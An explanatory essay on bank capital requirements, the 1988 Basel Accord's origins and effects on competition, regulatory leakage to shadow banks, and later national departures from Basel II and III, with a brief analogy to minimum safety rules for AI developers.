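# Basel bank capital rules as a common minimum, the leakage of risk to shadow banks, and what both imply for AI safety rules

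## How a bank capital requirement works and why a country hesitates to tighten it alone

A bank capital requirement makes a bank fund at least a set share of its assets with its owners' money instead of with deposits and other debt. Governments impose such requirements so that a bank can lose money on its loans and still repay its depositors. Since 1988 many countries have based their rules on a common minimum drawn up by the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank supervisors. The committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988) aims to make the international banking system sounder and to reduce the competitive inequality that arises when banks in different countries face different rules.

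Banks regard capital as expensive, so a government may worry that raising its own requirement will send business to banks elsewhere. A common minimum removes that worry, but only about competition among the firms it covers.

### Capital, risk weights and the ratio

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its owners and absorbs losses before depositors and lenders do. It consists mainly of what shareholders paid for their shares and profits the bank has kept. The bank lends this money out just as it lends out its deposits. Newspapers often describe capital as money a bank "sets aside", which Farag, Harland and Nixon (2013), in a primer for the Bank of England, call misleading because capital is a source of funds, not an asset.

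Take a bank whose only asset is a $100 million loan to a company:

| What the bank owns | $ million | Where the money came from | $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate loan | 100 | Deposits and other debt | 92 |
| | | Capital | 8 |
| Total | 100 | Total | 100 |

If the company repays only $95 million, the bank's capital falls to $3 million and the depositors lose nothing. A loss of more than $8 million would leave the bank owing more than it owns, and someone other than the owners would bear the excess.

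Some assets are much likelier to lose value than others, so regulators give each class of asset a percentage called a risk weight. Multiplying every asset by its weight and adding up the results gives the bank's risk-weighted assets. The capital ratio is then

capital ratio = capital ÷ risk-weighted assets.

The minimum ratio has been 8% since the 1988 agreement. The Basel Committee's current standard, *Calculation of minimum risk-based capital requirements*, also requires common equity (ordinary shares and retained profits) of at least 4.5% of risk-weighted assets, plus a buffer of 2.5%. The table below applies the 8% minimum to a larger bank, using US risk weights from the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Capital Requirements* (updated July 2026).

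| Asset | $ million | Risk weight | Risk-weighted assets | Capital needed at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Treasury bonds | 100 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Claims on other US banks | 100 | 20% | 20 | 1.6 |
| First-lien home mortgages | 100 | 50% | 50 | 4 |
| Corporate loans | 100 | 100% | 100 | 8 |
| Total | 400 | | 170 | 13.6 |

This bank meets the 8% minimum with capital worth only 3.4% of its total assets. The gap can be wider in practice. *Fallacies, Irrelevant Facts, and Myths in the Discussion of Capital Regulation* (Admati, DeMarzo and colleagues, 2013) notes that many important banks report core capital of 10% or more of risk-weighted assets when it is often no more than 1% to 3% of total assets. Regulators therefore also apply a leverage ratio, which ignores the risk weights, as a backstop.

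The weights are also coarse. The political scientist Oatley points out in *The Dilemmas of International Financial Regulation* that the 1988 rules gave a loan to a company with the best possible credit rating the same weight as a loan to a heavily indebted start-up. Both loans require the same capital, but the start-up pays more interest, so a bank has reason to prefer lending to the start-up. Doing so increases the bank's risk without changing its capital ratio.

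The 8% is a floor, meaning every covered firm must meet it and may exceed it. In the United States, a bank that drops below it may not pay dividends and has 45 days to give its regulator a plan for restoring its capital.

Governments regulate how much capital banks hold because others share the losses when a bank fails. Deposit insurance and emergency lending protect depositors, who then have less reason to care how the bank behaves. Troubled banks also harm each other, because selling assets to restore their capital ratios pushes down the prices of assets that other banks hold. Admati and colleagues calculate that a bank with capital of 3% of its assets must sell more than $33 million of assets to restore that ratio after losing $1 million. With capital of 12.5%, it would have to sell about $8 million.

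### What a higher requirement costs a bank

If the minimum rises from 8% to 12%, the bank with the single corporate loan needs $12 million of capital but has only $8 million. It could reduce its lending by calling in or selling a third of the loan, so that $8 million is again enough. Or it could keep the whole loan and issue $4 million of new shares, using the money either to pay off debt or to buy Treasury bonds, which have a risk weight of zero.

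Banks may well still cut loans to meet a higher requirement. Kashyap, Stein and Hanson (2010) consider the same increase from 8% to 12% in *An Analysis of the Impact of “Substantially Heightened” Capital Requirements*. Investors tend to read a share issue as a sign that managers think the shares are overpriced, so a bank that must act quickly may prefer cutting loans to issuing shares. With more time, it can build up the capital from profits. Admati and colleagues would prefer regulators to suspend dividends and set a schedule of share issues for all banks, since investors learn nothing about a bank from an issue that a regulator ordered.

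After the bank has made the change, the higher requirement can still raise its annual cost of funding. Say shareholders expect a return of 10% a year and lenders charge 4%. At 8% capital, funding the loan costs the bank 0.08 × 10% + 0.92 × 4% = 4.48% a year. At 12% capital, it costs 0.12 × 10% + 0.88 × 4% = 4.72%. The difference is 0.24 percentage points, or $240,000 a year on the $100 million loan.

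Even a difference that small can matter to a bank, because in many kinds of lending cheap funding is nearly the only advantage one bank has over another. A carmaker, by contrast, can win customers with its engineering or its brand. Kashyap and colleagues suggest that a bank whose funding costs just 0.20 percentage points more than its rivals' may lose most of its business, though they offer the figure as an illustration, not a measurement. They do have indirect evidence of this competitive pressure. When US states opened their banking markets to more competitors between the 1970s and the early 1990s, banks' equity fell by about half a percentage point of assets, from an average of just over 7%, and it fell most among the banks that had held the most.

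There is a serious objection to the arithmetic above. It holds the return on equity at 10% while the bank becomes safer. The economists Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller showed in 1958 that, in a market without taxes, subsidies or other distortions, the mix of debt and equity does not change a firm's total cost of funding. The loan is as risky as before, but the risk now falls on $12 million of shareholders' money instead of $8 million, so each dollar bears two thirds as much. Shareholders had wanted 6 points more than lenders for bearing the risk. They should now settle for 4:

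| | 8% capital | 12% capital, return on equity unchanged | 12% capital, return on equity adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return shareholders expect | 10% | 10% | 8% |
| Cost from equity | 0.80% | 1.20% | 0.96% |
| Cost from debt | 3.68% | 3.52% | 3.52% |
| Total funding cost | 4.48% | 4.72% | 4.48% |

Admati and colleagues center their case for much higher requirements on the argument that the extra cost vanishes, and the data support it fairly well. Kashyap and colleagues measured how strongly the shares of large US banks moved with the stock market from 1976 to 2008. In theory, doubling a typical bank's equity should cut that sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.45. Their estimate implies a fall to 0.58, or about 70% of the predicted drop. They caution that riskier banks may choose different levels of equity, which would make the comparison less reliable.

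The remaining cost comes largely from public policy. Companies can deduct interest from taxable profit but not dividends, so a bank that replaces debt with equity pays more tax. At the 35% US corporate tax rate of the time, Kashyap and colleagues put the effect of a four-point rise in capital at 0.10 percentage points, or 0.18 under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. The Clearing House, an association of large banks, paid for the study, which makes its low estimates more persuasive. Government guarantees also favor debt. If lenders expect a rescue, they charge the bank little for its risk, and the bank gives up that subsidy on each dollar of debt it replaces with equity.

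Admati and colleagues insist that these costs are private, not social, because taxpayers gain what the bank loses in tax relief and cheap guarantees. But DeAngelo and Stulz (2013), in *Why High Leverage is Optimal for Banks*, argue that people pay a premium for safe, liquid claims such as deposits, so a bank that issues fewer of them produces less of something useful. This argument has some force against a rule that reduces deposits but less against one that reduces bonds, and in 2010 about a third of US commercial banks' funding was neither deposits nor equity.

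On balance, raising capital requirements by a few percentage points seems to cost society little. But borrowers choose between banks by comparing interest rates, which depend on the banks' private costs. A bank that loses a tax break its foreign rival keeps is therefore at a real disadvantage, however much taxpayers gain.

### The choice between two countries

A government considering raising its requirement alone must weigh this disadvantage. The payoffs below are invented for illustration. A country that tightens gains 2 from safer banks at home, and its neighbor gains 1, because banking crises spread across borders. If only one country tightens, business worth 3 moves from its banks to its neighbor's.

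| | Country B tightens | Country B keeps its old rule |
|---|---|---|
| Country A tightens | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets −1, B gets 4 |
| Country A keeps its old rule | A gets 4, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

Both governments would rather see both tighten than neither. But A does better by keeping its old rule whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B tightens, and 0 instead of −1 if B does not. B faces the same payoffs, so both keep their old rules and get 0. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

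A common floor rules out the cases in which one country tightens and the other does not. Each government now compares the 3 it gets if both tighten with the 0 it gets if neither does, so it has reason to agree. Bankers call the result a level playing field, meaning that competitors face the same regulatory costs. But each government is still tempted to get 4 instead of 3 by staying loose while the other tightens, so the floor holds only if somebody checks that governments apply it.

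Formal models differ on whether countries set lower capital standards when they act separately. *Competition Among Regulators* (Marquez and Dell'Ariccia, 2001) assumes that regulators care about their own banks' profits as well as about stability, and finds that regulators acting separately set lower standards than a central one would. *Regulatory Competition in Capital Standards with Selection Effects among Banks* starts from the fact that several countries have gone above the internationally agreed minimum. In its model, a strict rule in one country shifts risk to foreign taxpayers and reduces the total supply of credit, and governments that care equally about bank profits, taxpayers and consumers set higher standards separately than they would have agreed together.

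The payoff table is consistent with both results. If the business at stake is worth 1 instead of 3, a country that tightens alone gets 2 − 1 = 1, which is more than 0, so the dilemma disappears. A government therefore hesitates when it expects to lose more in business than it gains in safety. This is more likely for loans to large companies, which can borrow anywhere, than for loans to small firms that depend on a bank that knows them.

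It also depends on what a government counts. Admati and colleagues object that the success of a country's banks is not the same as the good of the country. Before 2008, Irish banks did very well in property lending, and Switzerland's UBS won a large share of the market in repackaged subprime mortgages. Taxpayers in both countries would have been better off if those banks had failed to win that business. A finance ministry that included the likely cost of rescues would put a number lower than 4 in the lax country's box. Ministries do not always include that cost, and the pull toward lower requirements persists. Since 2025, US regulators have issued final and proposed rules that would together reduce the capital banks must have, according to the Congressional Research Service.

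### The perimeter and leakage

A common floor levels costs only among the firms it covers. The line between the firms and activities a rule covers and those it does not is called the rule's perimeter. Suppose both countries now set the requirement for the corporate loan at 12%. On the simple arithmetic, every bank funds the loan at 4.72%, so no bank has an edge over another. An investment fund that makes the same loan is outside the perimeter and faces no capital requirement. Its funding cost has fallen by 0.24 percentage points relative to that of every bank in both countries, or by 0.10 if only the tax effect counts.

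Leakage occurs when a rule causes a regulated activity, or its risk, to move somewhere the rule does not apply. It often involves regulatory arbitrage, which means rearranging an activity to lower its regulatory cost without much changing its economic substance. Lending can leak by several routes. A bank can move loans off its balance sheet into a conduit, a legally separate vehicle that buys loans or securities with short-term borrowed money, usually under the bank's own guarantee. Borrowers can turn to nonbank lenders, also called shadow banks, which provide credit without being subject to bank capital rules, or to foreign banks whose home regulators require less capital. A government can also adopt the international minimum in name but weaken it in the details. The 1988 agreement left some risk weights to national discretion, though the Basel Committee expected the effect to be negligible.

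Leakage can defeat the purpose of a requirement as well as take business from banks. Kashyap and colleagues warn that if loans move to funds that rely on short-term debt, the financial system may be no safer even though each bank is. They want minimum margins on securities backed by loans, whoever holds them. Admati and colleagues are less worried, because the vehicles that failed in 2007 could not have borrowed without guarantees from regulated banks, and supervisors had the power to stop those guarantees. Neither group treats leakage as a reason to leave requirements low.

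The comparison with artificial intelligence starts from the same table of payoffs. A company that tests a new model for longer, or accepts weaker performance in return for more reliable behavior, bears a safety cost, which is the money, time or performance a developer gives up to make a system safer. A rival that skips this work can release sooner or charge less, so each company may hold back from precautions it would accept if the others did too. An AI safety floor, meaning a binding minimum of safety measures for covered developers, could let each of them bear the cost without losing ground to the others. The floor would also have a perimeter, which legislators might draw by the amount of computation a developer uses in training, and a developer outside it would gain an advantage over those inside.

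## The 1988 Basel Accord, its origin and its effect on competition

The Basel Accord of July 1988 set the first common minimum for bank capital, after fourteen years of talks among the supervisors of the main industrial countries. For most of that time, the supervisors compared methods and agreed on little that was binding. In 1987, the United States and Britain agreed on their own rule and pressed first Japan and then the other countries to join. Banks' capital ratios rose in the years after the accord, but it is much less clear whether competition between banks became fairer.

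### From the bank failures of 1974 to a US law of 1983

Two bank failures in 1974 brought the supervisors together. Franklin National collapsed in the United States, and Herstatt, a small German bank, failed after speculating on exchange rates, which disturbed currency markets well outside Germany. That September the central bank governors who met at the Bank for International Settlements in Basel set up a standing committee on bank regulation, which later became the Basel Committee. *How Banking Crises Drive Capital Regulation*, a history of capital rules in Britain, Switzerland and the United States, quotes its first chairman, George Blunden, as saying that the committee's main objective was “to help ensure the solvency and liquidity of banks”.

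The committee's members came from the eleven countries of the Group of Ten and from Luxembourg. The committee could not pass laws, so each country had to write the committee's agreements into its own rules. In its early years the committee promoted the principle that a bank's home country should supervise the whole bank, including its foreign subsidiaries. Meanwhile, supervisors in the European Economic Community were working out how to compare banks' solvency. By 1980 they had a ratio that weighted each asset at 0, 20 or 100% according to its risk, much as the Accord later did, but they set no minimum for it.

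The debt crisis of the 1980s made a minimum standard for bank capital a political matter. US banks had lent heavily to Latin American governments, and when the borrowers had trouble repaying in 1982, the US banking system came close to bankruptcy. The US government wanted the International Monetary Fund to lend the debtors more so they could keep paying. That required a larger American contribution, which Congress had to approve at a time of high unemployment, and many members saw it as a bailout for reckless banks. Congress approved the money and demanded stricter bank regulation in return (Blom, 2011, *Banking on the public*).

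The banks objected, and their regulators were also reluctant. Paul Volcker, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, warned that higher capital charges would weaken American banks against foreign ones. The regulators offered Congress a five-point plan without a capital standard. But bankers had successfully challenged the regulators' legal authority to set capital levels, which turned Congress toward a firm rule. The International Lending Supervision Act of 1983 provided for capital standards for all US banks. It also directed the Federal Reserve to seek an international agreement, to address the concern about competitiveness.

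The United States was now close to the position of the country in the payoff table above that tightens its rules while its neighbor does not. Volcker took the problem to Basel in 1984 and suggested that banks everywhere hold capital of at least 5% of their total assets. The governors rejected the idea, and one insider recalled that Volcker's plans were “greeted with a yawn”. The committee had earlier produced a six-tier definition of capital and a list of seven risk categories, which required no country to change its existing practice. The Europeans were also working on their own project.

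### The joint US and British proposal

In January 1986 US regulators published a risk-weighted capital rule for comment. American banks protested that it would handicap them against foreign rivals, chiefly Japanese ones. According to *Preference Formation, Negotiations and Implementation* (Tamura 2005), a study of Japan's part in the Basel talks, Japanese banks operated with much thinner capital and accounted for more than a third of international lending in the mid-1980s. The US regulators concluded that they could not impose the rule at home unless foreign banks faced something similar. The Basel Committee was moving slowly, so they approached the Bank of England.

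The Bank of England had several reasons to agree. It already used risk weights, it wanted a way to treat banks' growing off-balance-sheet business, and it disliked the standard the European Community was developing. Low-capital Japanese competitors were also troubling banks in London. Brian Quinn of the Bank and William Taylor of the Federal Reserve began negotiating in the autumn of 1986.

The American and British negotiators' main difficulty was agreeing on what to count as capital. The Americans counted certain convertible bonds that the British did not, and the British counted some kinds of perpetual preferred stock that the Americans did not. The negotiators put the forms that both sides accepted into one class, which a bank could count in full, and the disputed forms into another, which it could count only up to a limit. This let them agree on a capital ratio without first resolving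 the dispute.

The two countries announced their proposal on January 8, 1987. Lichtenstein (1988) points out in *Introductory Note to the Basle Committee Paper on Proposals for International Convergence* that the US agencies put off final action until more countries had joined, because US banks' main competitors came from Japan and the rest of Western Europe.

Other governments now had a strong reason to take part because they feared their banks would lose access to New York and London. The United States postponed licenses for several Japanese banks seeking to enter its market, and American and British officials urged Japan to join. Japanese banks took the danger seriously because exclusion from the two cities would have ruined their international business.

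The payoff table shows why such a threat can work. A country that stays loose while the other tightens gets 4, and if both tighten it gets 3. If the country that stays loose also loses access to the other's market, and that access is worth more than 1, it does better to tighten. Few countries could make the same threat, because it requires a market that foreign banks need.

The smaller members of the committee resented being presented with a finished deal. Markus Lusser, vice-president of the Swiss National Bank, warned that the procedure could make countries less willing to cooperate in the long run.

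### The concession to Japanese banks

Japan was the hardest case because its banks held large amounts of shares in other companies. Their accounts showed the shares at the price the banks had paid, but after years of rising prices in Tokyo, the shares were worth far more. The difference is an unrealized gain, a profit the bank would make only if it sold. Japanese rules let banks count 70% of such gains as capital, while the US and British proposal counted none.

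At the committee's meeting in April 1987, the Japanese delegates said that their banks had long used these gains to cover bad loans. The Americans and the British replied that share prices were too volatile, and the Germans opposed any widening of the definition, which left Japan isolated.

It made more progress in June, when Taylor led a delegation to Tokyo. The Japanese Ministry of Finance had calculated major banks' capital ratios under roughly the proposed formula. British banks had the highest ratios and Japanese banks the lowest, with American banks in between. Yet Moody's gave its top rating to nine Japanese banks and only one large American bank, J.P. Morgan. BankAmerica's debt was below investment grade. The ministry argued that a formula that ranked so many of the best-rated banks lowest was a poor measure of their strength, and the Americans dropped their outright opposition.

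The argument was weaker than its success suggests. The Japanese banks' high ratings probably owed something to Japan's policy of letting no bank go bankrupt. The Americans may have been swayed more by the size of the Japanese banks, which were seven of the world's ten largest. An agreement without them would have done little for American competitors.

In August the Japanese bankers' federation stopped insisting on 70%, because rising share prices had made a smaller fraction sufficient. On September 13 officials from the three countries met in London and settled on 45%. Tamura traces the figure to Japanese tax. A bank that sold shares at a profit paid 50 to 60% of the gain in tax and so kept around 45%. The Basel Committee justifies the 55% discount as an allowance for both the tax and the volatility of share prices. But the tax alone accounts for nearly all of the discount, which left almost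 no allowance for a fall in the market.

Tamura argues that the ministry wanted stronger banks and used the talks to get them, because Japan's banks were not meeting its domestic guidelines. Officials leaked selected information to suggest that the international terms might be severe. Blom instead reads the episode as Japan giving in to pressure and saving what it could, and writes that the ministry saw no need for its banks to hold more capital. The banks raised about ¥10 trillion in equity between 1987 and 1989, although their assets grew at a similar pace.

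Tamura's account relies partly on interviews with officials, who had reason to present a concession as a plan. But the ministry announced stricter domestic rules in August and September 1987, before any agreement in Basel required it to. The announcements also strengthened its negotiating position, so they fit both accounts, but Tamura's explains more of what the ministry did at home.

### The draft and the final text

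Once Japan had agreed, the remaining members argued mostly about what else could count as capital. Germany wanted a strict definition, while France wanted to include the reserves that its banks had built up against losses on Latin American loans. The second class of capital was useful again because it could include items that some countries valued and others distrusted.

In December 1987 the committee published a draft, *Proposals for international convergence of capital measurement and capital standards* (1987), which already contained the 45% rule. National authorities had six months to consult their banks, and the committee sent the draft to supervisors in other countries.

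*Outcome of the consultative process on proposals for international convergence*, the Basel Committee's note on the results, describes which changes it accepted and which it refused. Banking associations in every member country had asked for lower weights on claims on safer countries. The committee granted them for members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, and for any country with a special lending arrangement with the International Monetary Fund, though it conceded that this dividing line was arbitrary. It also extended the reduced weight for home mortgages to rented housing, because in some member countries relatively few people owned their homes. But it refused changes to the definition of capital that would have favored one country's banks or weakened the emphasis on shareholders' money. One member country, which the committee did not name, still thought the definition too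 loose.

The final text of July 1988 aimed for a sound banking system and less “competitive inequality among international banks”. It gave those banks until the end of 1992 to reach the 8% minimum, with an interim target of 7.25% at the end of 1990. At least half of the capital had to be tier 1, meaning shareholders' equity and published reserves. The rest could be tier 2, which included hidden reserves, general provisions for future loan losses and gains on shares, counted at a discount. Subordinated debt, which a failed bank repays only after its other debts, also counted as tier 2, but only up to half the amount of tier 1. Each government could decide which tier 2 items to accept and could set a higher minimum.

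The main risk weights were:

| Weight | Claims |
|---|---|
| 0% | OECD governments; other governments, if the loan is in their own currency and the bank funds it in that currency |
| 20% | OECD banks; banks anywhere, if the loan has no more than a year to run |
| 50% | Mortgages on homes that the borrower lives in or rents out |
| 100% | Companies; non-OECD governments in foreign currency; non-OECD banks, if the loan has more than a year to run |

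The last row reflects the debt crisis. A dollar loan to the government of Turkey, an OECD member, required no capital, while the same loan to Chile's government, which was not yet a member, required 8%. No government outside the OECD had a seat on the committee.

Off-balance-sheet commitments also counted, at a fraction of their face value, but credit lines of up to a year required no capital. The Accord covered only the risk that borrowers fail to repay. It left other risks, such as a change in interest rates, to each country.

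The committee set the 8% minimum “by the seat of the pants”, as Peter Cooke, its chairman at the time, later put it, rather than deriving it from an estimate of how much banks might lose. Members had discussed 10% in 1985 and 9% in 1987, and the committee's calculations put most banks between 7 and 10%. Swiss banks would have little trouble complying, American and British banks would manage if they could count subordinated debt, and French and Japanese banks fell short. The 8% minimum would therefore make the weakest banks adjust but was still low enough for every government to sign. Their agreement gave no assurance that 8% was enough to keep banks safe.

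The Accord later spread far beyond the countries that wrote it. Quillin notes that more than 100 countries had adopted it by the late 1990s, although it had no enforcement mechanism. Lichtenstein, writing when only the draft existed, thought the agreement left “no room for competitive laxity in capital requirements”. That was too confident, because governments could choose among the tier 2 items and still had to interpret and enforce the rest.

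### What the fall in share prices did

The concession to Japan made how much a bank could lend depend on the stock market. For example, a bank might have risk-weighted assets of ¥100 billion, shares that it bought for ¥2 billion and that are now worth ¥10 billion, and ¥5 billion of other capital.

| ¥ billion | Before | After share prices halve |
|---|---|---|
| Market value of the shares | 10 | 5 |
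| Price the bank paid | 2 | 2 |
| Unrealized gain | 8 | 3 |
| 45% of the gain | 3.6 | 1.35 |
| Other capital | 5 | 5 |
| Total capital | 8.6 | 6.35 |
| Capital ratio | 8.6% | 6.35% |

Share prices fall by 50%, but the gain that counts as capital falls by more than 60%, because the price the bank paid does not change. The bank, which had comfortably met the minimum, must now either raise ¥1.65 billion when investors are least willing to buy shares or cut its risk-weighted assets by about a fifth.

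The Nikkei index of Tokyo share prices reached almost 40,000 at the end of 1989, and one leading securities house had expected 80,000 by the mid-1990s. Instead the index spent much of the early 1990s near 19,000. In July 1991 the investment bank Salomon Brothers estimated that nine of eleven large Japanese banks would have capital of at least 8% with the Nikkei at 24,500, but only one would with the index at 18,500.

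Unrealized gains made up 93% of Japanese banks' tier 2 capital in 1988, 70% in 1990 and 40% in 1992, according to *Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour* (Jackson, Furfine and colleagues, 1999), an evidence review commissioned by the Basel Committee. The falling share probably overstates the loss of capital, since the banks also issued subordinated debt, which raised the rest of tier 2. But they had to pay interest on that debt, whereas the gains had cost them nothing.

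Banks also reduced their exposure to other financial firms by 4% and to foreign borrowers by 2% in 1991, apparently to improve their ratios. They cut foreign exposure by a further 10% in 1993 and 18% in 1994. One statistical study in the review found that share prices explained almost none of the movement in Japanese bank lending before 1984 but a good deal of it from 1984 to 1992. Part of that link predates the Accord and may only reflect a boom that raised both share prices and lending. Jackson and colleagues think the loss of capital is the more likely cause for the early 1990s.

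The concession therefore helped Japanese banks meet the standard while share prices were high, but hurt them when prices fell. If the Americans and the British had kept to their original position, Japanese banks would have needed more equity in 1988, when it was cheap, and would have entered the slump with capital that did not shrink with the Nikkei.

### Why governments agreed

Scholars disagree about the Accord's purpose. The political scientist Ethan Kapstein, who wrote the first influential account, treats it as a response to a shared danger. In his view, banks had become so closely connected across borders that a failure in one country threatened others. No supervisor could protect its own system alone, so supervisors worked together, led by the United States and Britain, to provide stability that would benefit them all.

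This explains why the committee kept returning to capital, but it does not explain the timing very well. The danger was at least as great in 1984, when the debt crisis was at its height and Volcker's proposal made no progress, as in 1987, when members suddenly began to negotiate seriously. Between those years, the United States and Britain had made it risky for other members to stay out of an agreement.

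Oatley and Nabors (1998) base their explanation in *Redistributive Cooperation* on that use of power. In their view, American politicians were caught between voters who wanted stricter regulation and banks that did not want to pay for it. An international rule could solve this problem by shifting income from Japanese banks to American ones. They conclude that the Accord offered no joint gains, and that other countries accepted it only because the United States had used its financial power to remove the status quo as an option.

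The postponed licenses and the American banks' complaints about Japan support the claim about motives, but the outcome supports it less. Japanese banks obtained a concession that broadly satisfied them, and Blom reports that officials interviewed in the 1990s contradicted the idea that the United States had shifted costs onto its competitors. Oatley and Nabors could answer that the United States may have planned to redistribute income even if it failed to do so.

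Their claim that there were no joint gains is harder to defend. If Tamura is right, Japan's own regulators wanted their banks to hold more capital. *How Banking Crises Drive Capital Regulation* summarizes work by the historian Alexis Drach, who finds that most European governments also wanted stronger banks and were looking for a common standard before the Americans and the British pushed for faster progress.

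David Singer, another political scientist, starts with the regulators, who must keep banks stable without making them uncompetitive and who answer to politicians who may punish them for failing at either. Normally regulators can trade one aim against the other, but they cannot when confidence in the banks is falling and foreign rivals under looser rules are gaining business. An international standard then becomes attractive because it lets regulators tighten their rules without driving business to those rivals.

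Singer's account fits the American events most closely of the three. The Federal Reserve resisted capital rules when it could, sought an international agreement once Congress had acted, and found a partner in a British regulator with similar worries. The account also fits the Japanese ministry, which had to defend its banks abroad while pressing them to become safer at home. It explains less about countries such as Switzerland, whose banks already had plenty of capital.

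The explanations are compatible if each applies to a different stage. Domestic pressure on regulators explains why the United States started the process, and fear of losing access to New York and London explains why other countries joined when they did. A shared interest in safer banks helps explain why so many countries kept the standard afterwards, when nobody was threatening to exclude them.

### Whether competition became more equal

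Several economists have tried to measure the Accord's effect on competition through share prices. If investors think a new rule will reduce a bank's profits, its shares should fall when they learn of it. An event study estimates how a bank's shares usually move with the market, then compares their actual movement around an announcement with the movement expected from that pattern. The difference is called the abnormal return. For example, if a bank's shares usually move one-for-one with the market, and they rise 3% on the day of the announcement while the market rises 1%, the abnormal return is 2%.

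In 1991, Cooper, Kolari and Wagster applied this method to 27 large banks in Canada, Japan, Britain and the United States. They used twelve announcements, from the joint proposal of January 1987 to the signing of the Accord in July 1988. Shares in the Canadian, British and American banks did worse than expected, and the American banks suffered most. On this evidence, the Accord hurt the banks it was supposed to help. The effect on Japanese banks was unclear, perhaps because investors did not yet know how regulators would treat their shareholdings.

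Wagster studied the same period again in *Impact of the 1988 Basle Accord on International Banks* (1996), with eighteen announcements, 57 banks, three more countries and a more elaborate statistical model. This time the non-Japanese banks' losses were not significant, and shareholders in Japanese banks gained 31.63%. Wagster concluded that the Accord had not removed the cheap funding that allowed Japanese banks to undercut their rivals.

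The two studies share an author and cover the same eighteen months, yet they find that different banks were affected. The later one is better designed, but results that change this much with the method deserve caution. The evidence on American banks alone is no clearer. Eyssell and Arshadi found in 1990 that the shares of 27 large US banks fell at three announcements between 1986 and 1988. But shares in the banks for which the requirement was more binding fell further than the rest only at the first announcement. If the cost of raising capital had caused the losses, one would expect those banks to do worse each time.

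Even a reliable estimate of the gain in share prices would not show whether Japanese banks kept a cost advantage. A share price moves when news changes what investors expect a bank to earn. If shareholders in Japanese banks had feared that New York and London would close to them, any agreement that removed the danger would have raised the price, including one that made their banks hold more capital. Wagster interprets the gain in a similar way, arguing that the Accord in effect accepted the market share that Japanese banks had already won and calmed political hostility toward them.

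A fall in American bank shares would also be ambiguous. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a bank's shares may drop because a capital rule stops it from taking full advantage of government guarantees, in which case the loss to shareholders would be a gain to taxpayers. The news is hard to date, since Japanese officials were leaking information to their banks throughout 1987. Investors can also be wrong, and few people buying Japanese bank shares in 1988 foresaw how the stock market would affect those banks' capital two years later.

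Capital rules are only one of the things that determine a bank's costs. Scott and Iwahara (1995), in *In Search of a Level Playing Field*, compared Japan and the United States and concluded that the Accord had not significantly leveled competition between their banks. They attributed this to differences in safety nets, accounting, tax and how regulators do their job. For example, Japan let its banks deduct part of their losses on Latin American loans from taxable income, and its policy of letting no bank fail reassured lenders. The committee recognized that tax differences distorted comparisons between banks but left them alone because it had no authority over tax.

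The cost of equity also differed between countries, so banks that held the same proportion of capital under a common ratio still paid different prices for it. One study that Jackson and colleagues discuss estimated the cost, after inflation, at 12.0% a year for US banks and 3.2% for Japanese banks between 1984 and 1990. On those figures, equity worth 4% of assets costs a US bank 0.48% of its assets a year and a Japanese bank 0.13%. That gap of 0.35 percentage points is larger than the 0.20 points that Kashyap and colleagues suggested might lose a bank most of its business. Doubling both banks' equity would double the gap to 0.70 points.

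The estimates may exaggerate the difference, since investors who could move money freely between countries would not have accepted such a low return in Japan for long. The overall cost of funding, including deposits and other debt, probably matters more. The Accord could also have narrowed the gap if shareholders accepted a low return in Japan because they expected the government to protect the banks. A higher capital minimum would then have made that protection worth less and brought Japanese banks' cost of equity closer to that of ordinary companies. Nobody seems to have shown that this happened. Jackson and colleagues considered more than 130 papers on the Accord's effects and found no "persuasive evidence, one way or another" that it had significantly leveled the playing field.

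Capital ratios are easier to measure. The average for major banks in the Group of Ten rose from 9.3% of risk-weighted assets in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996. The lowest national average rose from 6.8% to 9.2%, so the countries with the thinnest capital reached the minimum. Regulation may not explain the whole increase, because a common measure also made it easier for investors to spot weak banks and pressure them.

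But the countries' capital ratios did not stay close together. Their standard deviation halved from 1.6 to 0.8 percentage points by 1992 and was back at 1.6 by 1996, when the highest national average was 13.8%. The Accord set only a minimum of 8%. Some supervisors required more, and banks that traded heavily with other large institutions may have wanted more capital to reassure them.

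## How governments depart from the agreed minimum in national rules

The Basel Committee's standards bind a bank only through national rules, and the Committee cannot compel a government to copy them faithfully. Countries that apply the same 8% minimum can therefore require quite different amounts of capital for the same loan. In March 2026 US regulators proposed rules that would be stricter than the latest Basel agreement in some places and looser in others. The regulators disagree about whether the stricter or the looser parts matter more.

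### Basel II and Basel III

In 2004 the Committee published Basel II, which offered banks two alternatives to the coarse weights of 1988. Under the standardized approach, regulators still set the weights but based them partly on credit ratings. Under the internal ratings-based approach, a bank with its supervisor's permission estimated how likely each borrower was to default and, in the advanced version, how much the bank would lose if that happened. The bank put these estimates into the Committee's formula, which gave the capital it needed to survive a year so bad that only one in a thousand would be worse.

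Small differences in these estimates can greatly change how much capital a bank needs. Suppose two banks each hold a $100 million loan to the same company, with two and a half years to run, and both expect to lose 45% of the money if the company defaults. One puts the chance of default at 0.25% a year and the other at 0.5%. The formula gives the first bank a risk weight of about 49% and the second about 70%, so the first needs $4.0 million of capital and the second $5.6 million. Both estimates could be honest, because among 1,000 such companies the first bank expects two or three defaults a year and the second expects five, and one year of results will rarely show which is right.

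After the 2008 financial crisis, Basel III required banks to hold more and better capital. It introduced the current common equity minimum, buffer and leverage ratio, and a surcharge for the largest banks. Its final part, agreed in 2017, restricted banks' use of their own models.

### Where national rules differ

Some differences begin with choices that the Basel text leaves open. US law, for example, forbids regulators to use outside credit ratings to set risk weights. Basel III lets countries with such a ban instead assign a weight of 65% to financially sound companies whose securities trade on a recognized exchange. According to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Open Board Meeting* (2026), the new US proposals would drop the exchange requirement. With a capital requirement of 8%, a $100 million loan to a sound but unlisted company would then need $5.2 million of capital instead of $8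 million.

Countries also define capital differently. In 1988 the argument was about Japanese banks' unrealized gains, and in the United States it is now about unrealized losses. A bank with $8 million of capital and $100 million of risk-weighted assets has a capital ratio of 8%. If its bonds have lost $2 million in value since it bought them and it must count that loss, the ratio falls to about 6%. The largest US banks must count such losses on bonds they might sell, but most other banks can ignore them.

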